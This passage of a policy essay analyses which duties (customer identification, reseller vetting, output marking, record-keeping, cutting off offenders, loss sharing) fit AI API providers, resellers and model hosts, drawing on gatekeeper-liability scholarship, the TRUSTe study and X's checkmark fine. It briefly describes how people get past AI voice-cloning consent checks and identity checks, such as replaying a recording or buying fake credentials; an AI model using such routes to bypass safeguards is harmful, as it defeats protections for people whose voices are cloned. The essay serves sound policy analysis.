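Legal scholars have studied these trade-offs for decades, mostly in cases involving accountants, lawyers and investment banks whose clients commit fraud. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) introduced the term "gatekeeper liability" for holding private parties liable when they can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign the accounts, and a phone carrier can refuse to connect a call. The gatekeeper doesn't commit the wrong and may not benefit much from it, so holding it liable needs a justification. Kraakman treats this as a practical question about what enforcement costs and how well it works.

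*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003), written after the Enron accounting scandal, warned that too much liability can drive out honest customers. A gatekeeper that faces more liability will charge more, and wrongdoers may be the customers most willing to pay.

Suppose the company in the model can't tell its customers apart and adds its $150 expected share of losses to everybody's price. A lamp shop that would pay only $100 extra leaves, while a fraudster who expects to steal $15,000 stays. If half the honest customers leave, the share of bad customers rises from 2% to about 3.9%, and the company has to recover about $294 from each remaining customer, which drives out more honest ones.

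Hamdani also recognised the opposite effect, that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and stop misconduct. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the company can find bad customers at a reasonable cost. Liability is most likely to do harm when a company has no practical way to check, so it is a poor way to punish a company that hosts model weights for pictures that people make at home. Liability is easier to defend for a company like Voice Broadcasting, which had the recording and could have played it.

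Another difficulty is that several companies usually handle the same customer. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) lists this among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with gatekeepers' financial dependence on their clients and their tendency to care more about escaping liability than preventing wrongdoing. In an earlier article, *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticised other scholars for assuming that each transaction has a single gatekeeper.

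Splitting a penalty can remove its effect. If two companies would share the $1 million fine equally, then at a 1% chance each expects to pay $100. Checking costs $120, so neither checks. Either would check if it faced the whole fine. One remedy is to make a single company responsible, preferably the one that can check most cheaply. The FCC's proposal that the company dealing directly with the caller should choose the grade follows this logic.

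### When the certified are worse than the uncertified

If a certifier gives its badge to anybody, and dishonest companies want it more than honest ones do, the badge may become a warning sign. Economists call this adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested for it among websites that displayed seals from privacy certifiers.

The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own answers about how they handled personal data. Edelman compared the certifiers' membership lists with an internet provider's list of about half a million of the most popular websites. To judge the sites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs from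 the sites on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware.

| Sites | Number in the sample | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type of web address, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined its applicants more closely, and its members did better than average. That could be luck, because the group included only three bad sites. BBBOnLine's stricter process was slow, and it had issued just 631 certificates.

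A seal is useful only if honest sites are more likely to have it than dishonest ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Nobody can yet use public figures to make this comparison for caller-ID grades.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. More importantly, TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were judging different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and didn't limit how many emails a site sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share visitors' addresses. When testers gave it one address, they received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe's seal may have been accurate about the policy, like the "verified business" badge on Harrow Lamps. So the study is evidence partly of false vouching and partly of visitors reading too much into a true statement.

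TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings and described its process as rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe read the applications, but they are compatible with Edelman's result. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change anything.

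Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore the seal, and websites should then have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some people learn slowly and others never do. TRUSTe began with respectable members, and its seal appeared on the sites of Microsoft and eBay, so later members could borrow a reputation that others had earned. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.)

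The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe over a different failure. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every member each year, but according to the FTC (2015), it skipped these reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and that its chief executive called the problems isolated.

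That is less than $200 for each missed review. Advocacy groups told the FTC that the sum was far too low to deter anyone. The FTC answered that it reflected a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it didn't do, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The advocacy groups were right, because in the model a penalty that only takes back the revenue makes *F* equal to *r*, and then checking never pays, even if the company is certain to be caught. Edelman had proposed the stronger sanction of making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. He also suggested that regulators publish the complaints about certified sites.

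### The fine for X's blue checkmark

The European Commission has since penalised X, formerly Twitter, over the meaning of its blue checkmark. The checkmark used to show that the platform had confirmed an account as authentic and notable. In April 2023 the company began giving it only to paying subscribers, without changing how it looked.

The Commission opened proceedings that December (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fine covered X's checkmark, its poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The Commission found that X's use of the checkmark for "verified accounts" deceived users (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).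 The Act doesn't require platforms to verify anybody, but it forbids them to suggest that they have when they haven't, according to the Polish telecoms regulator (UKE, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA*, 2025).

This kind of sanction avoids the main weakness of fines on individual cases. A badge is public, so the regulator doesn't have to find a particular scammer or prove that anyone lost money. In the model, *p* is close to 1 for a platform of X's size. The maximum fine is also high, at 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

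The drawback is that a company can comply by claiming less, without doing any more checking. X now calls these accounts "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic Area, and describes the change as "business as usual". X explains on its help page that the checkmark doesn't mean it has seen anyone's ID. Subscribers need a confirmed phone number, a name and photo, recent activity and no signs of deception. This is more honest, and a user who reads the page will know what the badge means.

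Most users won't read it. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, point out that the badge's meaning changed but its appearance didn't, which helps scammers. They also want X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with the badge. X lists priority for replies among its subscriber benefits, so a scammer who pays gets a larger audience as well as a familiar symbol. Changing the symbol would probably have been more effective than changing the word.

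X submitted its remedies for the checkmark in March 2026. The plan the Commission accepted in July covered the advertising archive and researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

X and its owner, Elon Musk, filed cases in February 2026 asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September the US government applied to join on their side, arguing in the Justice Department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the Commission had overreached by holding Musk personally liable and taking his unrelated companies into account. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), and the case was still pending that autumn. The US objections concern whom the Commission may fine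 and how far its powers reach, so if the court annulled the decision on those grounds, it might never decide whether selling the old badge to new customers deceived anyone.

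## Which duties fit API providers and model hosts

The European Commission could act against X because X had chosen to display a badge. AI companies display few badges, so lawmakers would have to decide which statements to require from them and what checks should stand behind each one. The schemes for calls, pictures, payments and cloud computing suggest seven candidate duties:

- identify the customer;
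- vet resellers;
- mark output;
- grade one's own certainty, as a phone carrier does with A, B and C;
- keep records and answer tracing requests;
- cut off repeat offenders;
- share victims' losses.

These duties might fall to four kinds of business: large API providers, resellers of many models, inference hosts and weights hosts. Pixazo is a reseller, and its *AI Voice Cloning API* offers voice tools from ElevenLabs and MiniMax, along with openly published ones, through a single interface.

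A duty suits a business that has the necessary information and can check it cheaply. It suits the business less well if wrongdoers can easily get around the check, or if the check shuts out many honest customers. The table roughly rates how well each duty suits each type of business.

| Duty | Large API provider | Reseller of many models | Inference host | Weights host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | For risky features | Yes, since the provider often can't | For risky features | Some uploaders, not downloaders |
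| Vet resellers | Yes | Yes, if it sells to other resellers | Yes | Has none |
| Mark output | Yes | Leave marks in place | Yes | Test the most popular models |
| Grade its certainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | About uploaders only |
| Keep records and answer tracing requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | About uploads only |
| Cut off repeat offenders | Yes, with an appeal | Yes, with an appeal | Yes, with an appeal | Uploaders only |
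| Share losses | Only up to a low cap | If it can't name its customer | Only up to a low cap | No |

### Knowing customers and resellers

An honest customer with the right papers can pass an identity check quickly. Anthropic tells users that its check typically takes under five minutes. Dishonest customers can hire help to get past such checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes an informal network that developers in China use to reach foreign models. The network includes account farms, platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create fake credentials. Some participants exploit people who provide their biometric data.

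An identity check makes evasion harder but does not prevent it. It is useful against someone who needs 20,000 accounts, and for restricting access to the few model abilities that could do serious damage. Checking a student who wants help with an essay would probably do more harm than it prevented.

A weights host gains almost nothing by identifying downloaders, because one verified person can pass the file on to anyone else, as users did with Civitai's models. The host could reasonably ask more of someone who uploads a model that copies a real person's face or voice.

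Vetting resellers is a better use of an API provider's effort than vetting customers, because there are fewer resellers and each one brings in many people the provider doesn't know. The FCC's upstream checks look easier to justify than its customer checks for the same reason. A provider can ask who owns the reseller, what it records about its customers and whether it will answer tracing requests.

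An outsider can also test whether a reseller is supplying the model it claims to sell. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses factual questions near the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. The genuine model answers these consistently, while a cheaper substitute answers differently. A statistical test then checks whether the mismatch is too large to be chance. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that a seller would have had a financial reason to make and never flagged a genuine model.

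In an audit of 28 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, seven did not match the model they advertised. Most of the mismatches involved premium Claude models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites another audit of shadow APIs in which 45.83% of the checks failed. Both audits looked at unofficial sellers, so neither figure applies to ordinary resellers. But a company that lies about which model it is selling is a poor source of information about its customers.

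Vetting would hurt some honest businesses. A small reseller may serve people who have no international payment card, and a provider could decide that checking the reseller isn't worth the trouble.

### Marks, records and tracing

Marking AI-generated content is the easiest duty to assign. The company that runs the model adds the mark, and resellers and apps leave it in place. California and the EU already require most of this. A mark that identifies the model but not the user also excludes no one.

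A mark is much more useful to an investigator if somebody has kept the matching record. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of 20 ways to govern AI models while they are running, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud service for AI models keeps its own for 90 days in the standard tier. Life named Kramer 17 days after the fake Biden calls, within both periods. A woman who discovers a deepfake of herself after six months would be too late for either set of logs. OpenAI also lets approved customers arrange for it to keep no data.

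A provider could, for example, delete prompts after a month but keep the account, the time and a fingerprint of the output for two years. It could then confirm that a particular file came through a particular account without holding two years of private conversations.

Tracing could then work as it does for phone calls. The provider reads the identifier in the mark and names the reseller, which names the app builder, which names the user, and each has 24 hours to answer. The reseller is the link most likely to fail, because often nobody else can connect the provider's record to the app. Only a court or an authorised investigator should be able to make requests, because otherwise a stalker could find out who made an anonymous video.

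### Cutting customers off and sharing losses

Any of the four businesses can close an account, but none can easily tell whether the owner has opened another. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends tracking company officers and owners as well as company names. Its research on spyware sellers found that founders and staff routinely turn up at new firms when the old ones attract scrutiny, much as sanctioned phone carriers reappear.

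A shared list of banned customers, like the card networks' MATCH list, would help, but a mistake on it could lock an honest firm out of every provider at once. A listed company would need to be told the reason and be able to appeal. When a provider cuts off a reseller, it also cuts off the reseller's honest customers, so it should give those customers some notice unless the danger is immediate.

Sharing fraud losses works for UK bank transfers but fits AI companies badly. ElevenLabs charges about seven cents for a minute of speech through its API, according to Fora Soft, a software company. A 30-second clip brings in about 3.5 cents. If a fraudster used that clip to steal $5,000 and the provider had to refund half, the refund would equal the revenue from about 71,000 clips. A duty this large would force the provider to raise prices for everyone or stop offering voice cloning.

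If victims could claim only when a clip carried a provider's mark, the companies whose marks survived best would pay the most, and a provider could pay less by marking badly. A better rule would start with the provider and work down the chain, charging a capped share of the loss to the first company that can't name its own customer. A provider that keeps proper records would pay nothing, and a reseller that sells to anonymous accounts would bear the risk it created. The rule would still not cover clips that nobody can trace.

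A weights host should stay out of loss sharing altogether, because it can't watch what downloaders do.

### One cloned voice, three companies

Suppose a man takes half a minute of the owner's speech from a video on the Harrow Lamps website. He uploads it to a voice app and generates a message in her voice telling her bookkeeper to pay a £4,000 invoice today. The app builder buys access to the voice model from a reseller, which buys it from the API provider that runs the model.

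A grading scale for such clips could copy the one for phone calls:

- A: the company knows who asked for the clip and has confirmed that the person whose voice it copies agreed;
- B: the company knows who asked, but has not confirmed permission;
- C: the clip passed through the company's system, and it can't say who asked.

| Company | What it knows | Honest grade | How a false A would arise |
|---|---|---|---|
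| App builder | The user's account, the voice sample and the script | C with only an email address, B after an identity check, A after a real test of consent | It treats a ticked box as consent |
| Reseller | The app builder's account, and the request if it passes through | C | It repeats the app's A as its own, or grades the app builder instead of the user |
| API provider | The reseller's account, the sample, the script and the finished clip | C | It relies on a contract in which the reseller promises that every speaker has agreed |

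The API provider has the sample, the script and the clip, but it can honestly claim less about the person than the other two intermediaries can. It could still sign a statement that its model made the clip, which would be more reliable than anything they could say about the clip's origin. It could also refuse the job because of the script's content, without knowing who wrote it.

The app builder is the most likely source of a false A. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six products tested lacked basic protection against cloning a voice without permission. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box confirming permission, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing one from a computer. Descript asked for a recording of a specific consent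 statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service.

Some companies' checks may have improved since that 2025 test. ElevenLabs now allows its most realistic type of clone only for the user's own voice, Fora Soft reports. But weak checks are still offered. Scalabs' *Text-to-speech* shows developers a sample consent record that consists of a typed name and a date. If the man in the example typed the owner's name, the app would have a record that looked like her consent. The reseller might turn it into a field marked "consent: yes", and the provider might sign it. Each company would have accurately passed on what it received, just as Lingo accurately recorded that Life had signed a form.

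To prevent this, each company should sign only for the checks it made itself and pass on other grades under the name of the company that gave them. Content credentials already allow this because they separate the signer's own statements from those its software gathered. The provider's record would then read "made by our model; the app's company says the speaker agreed". An investigator would know whom to ask, and the app's company would be responsible for a false grade.

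A real consent test costs more than a tick box but is needed only once per voice. At a hypothetical $1, it would cost as much as about 14 minutes of generated speech. That would be negligible for an audiobook company but noticeable for an app that lets people try a voice once for free.

Even an accurate A could mislead the bookkeeper. The owner might have agreed to a clone for the shop's voicemail greeting, which an employee then used for the invoice message. The app builder could still honestly grade the clip A, because the grade would cover permission to copy the voice but not the words spoken. The bookkeeper might also never see the grade, since the message could reach her over an ordinary phone line.

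The route a request takes also affects what the provider can know. Some intermediaries pass requests on under each customer's own account. Cloudflare's *ElevenLabs* (2026), a guide to its gateway service, requires developers to supply their own ElevenLabs access token, so ElevenLabs can see the app's account. If the app ran an open model on an inference host, the host would take the provider's place. If the man ran the model on his own computer, no company could give a grade.

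### Proposals for customer checks

The best-known early proposal dealt with chips, not with people who use finished models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, asked the US government to make cloud companies check the customers that rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A cloud company would have to:

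- verify the customer's identity, directors and owners;
- ask what the computing is for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
- watch for changes in use that don't fit the stated purpose;
- keep records, and report customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold for checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, so only a handful of developers would have faced them in 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate how much computing a customer has used without opening its files. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip. Egan and Heim expected some customers to split a large project among several cloud companies. They wanted those companies to share information to catch this, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict such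 sharing between competitors.

Their history of banking also shows why enforcement matters. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 because regulators didn't enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers. It treats customer checks as one part of a system that could pause AI development.

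The threshold approach doesn't work for API providers, because the man with the cloned voice needs almost no computing power. API providers also have far more customers, and many of the requests come from software. Proposals for these providers therefore usually set the threshold by what the customer wants to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests bank-style vetting for users who want models with abilities that could be used for good or harm. OpenAI's Daybreak programme works similarly for cybersecurity.

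*How to Count AIs* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An agent taking economically significant actions would have to show credentials tied to a legal registration, and businesses dealing with it would have to check them. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare. The paper points out that banks already have to check their customers more thoroughly than coffee shops do.

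Most of the other 2026 proposals respond to distillation campaigns like those Anthropic reported in February. The Atlantic Council would require companies throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers to identify their suppliers and disclose their owners. Its analysis cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as US law allowed. Anthropic bars such subsidiaries, but a ban on certain owners does little against customers who lie about who they are. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

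According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo from IAPS, proxy services that resell access earn more as more requests pass through them, so they profit from the traffic that AI providers want to stop. The memo suggests that NIST set minimum standards for access controls and monitoring, mainly to help smaller providers and resellers. It also suggests sanctions under a 2022 law on trade-secret theft, which could reach resellers that gave significant support to the theft. Treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would, by the memo's own account, be a new reading of the law.

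These proposals protect AI companies from their customers, which the companies already have good reason to want. The bookkeeper needs protection from a stranger who is one of those paying customers. In Senate testimony, AI policy researcher Toner (2026) argued for measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. A reseller that must know its customers because of distillation could also help investigate a cloned voice.

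*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding AI developers for voluntary certification instead of imposing a duty on them. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify the developers, who would then gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

### What governments have adopted

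The closest thing to Egan and Heim's scheme now in force is the November 2026 rule on data centres. It requires overseas centres that serve companies from places such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press. Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, the rule doesn't cover ordinary domestic customers. Morrison Foerster notes that it also deleted the Biden administration's export category for AI model weights. Washington has therefore moved towards checks on renting chips and away from controls on weights.

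The government has also told an API provider whom it could serve. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. According to okhodjaev's *The Access List*, Anthropic turned the models off for all customers and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

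Congress has considered wider duties, but none appears to have become law. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously, would create a public list of companies that extract abilities from American models. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that it relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that change often. The government would also probably rely on AI companies' accusations when adding names to the list. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and explicit protection for open-source developers, academic researchers and security testers.

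The GUARD Act would affect far more people because it would require age checks for chatbots. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, according to the US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025). A typed date of birth would not be enough, and the definition of a chatbot is so broad that it could include customer-support systems and AI search, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* A company needs to know only that a user is an adult, but a passport check also reveals the user's name.

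Marking is the only one of the seven duties that the law now imposes widely on API providers. Hosts of model weights will face California's narrower rule in January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have chosen their own customer checks and can change them.

### Objections to identity checks

The privacy objection is stronger for AI than for phone service. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an identity check can tie those conversations to a passport. Checks also create collections of documents that attract thieves. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, points to a breach in Flanders that exposed data on about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities. The attacker got in through a recycling-centre contractor's server. Identity contractors such as the one Anthropic uses hold far more sensitive files.

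A contractor could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the documents and telling the provider only that the customer had passed. But an investigator who later asked for the customer's name would get nothing. Lawmakers have to weigh privacy against the ability to trace customers, and a sensible compromise is to keep names only for customers with access to dangerous capabilities.

Identity checks can also exclude honest users in poor or repressive countries. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, so a person whose replacement card is still in the post will fail the check. A dissident with a valid passport may have good reason not to show it to a company that her government could pressure or hack. Providers could accept other evidence, such as a university vouching for its researchers, but they would then rely on another party whose claims might be false.

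The Anthropic shutdown supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic probably turned the models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans. With better records, it could have kept serving Americans for those 19 days. But the same records would have made it easy to exclude people by nationality, perhaps for much longer, since fewer customers would have complained. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that deciding access on security grounds leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Any law that requires identity records should therefore limit how governments may use them.

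Large companies can spread the cost of checks over more customers. A compliance team costing $300,000 a year would add 30 cents per customer at a company with a million customers, but $100 at one with 3,000. Large providers might welcome a rule that drives small rivals out of business. Lawmakers could limit this by exempting low-risk services, and a standard from NIST would spare small companies the work of designing their own checks. Ball's scheme could make the imbalance worse if only rich developers can afford certification, because their smaller competitors would remain open to lawsuits.

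The most serious practical objection is that users will move to laxer sellers or to open models. ModelsLab's *ElevenLabs Alternative AI Voice Generation API* advertises celebrity voices and API access on its free plan. Scalabs says that listeners in blind tests prefer Chatterbox, an open voice model, to ElevenLabs about 63–65% of the time. This is a seller's claim, but a strict passport check at ElevenLabs would stop few determined fraudsters even if Chatterbox were only nearly as good.

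Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about controls in general. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already have working technology at a major provider, including ways to authenticate accounts and trace requests. But they work only against users of low or medium skill, and only if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a company backed by a hostile government's resources. One person made most of these ratings. A second rater reviewed seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

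Strict checks make most sense where closed models can do something dangerous that open ones can't, and providers should relax them when open models catch up. For cloned voices, it makes more sense to require consent tests and marks from every company that runs a model, including inference hosts, because many fraudsters will use whatever is convenient and regulators can easily find a seller that advertises celebrity voices.

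Companies facing the risk of liability ask for a safe harbour if they can document their care. That is reasonable for a small app builder who needs to know when she has done enough. But a safe harbour that accepts any documented procedure would encourage companies to choose the cheapest one, as a fault-based rule does when a token check counts as care. Ball's certifiers could be tempted to be lenient, as TRUSTe was, if they depend on fees from the companies they certify. The safe harbour should depend on how well the checks work. A regulator could have testers try to clone a voice without permission, as Consumer Reports did, and withdraw the protection from any company whose checks they easily get past.
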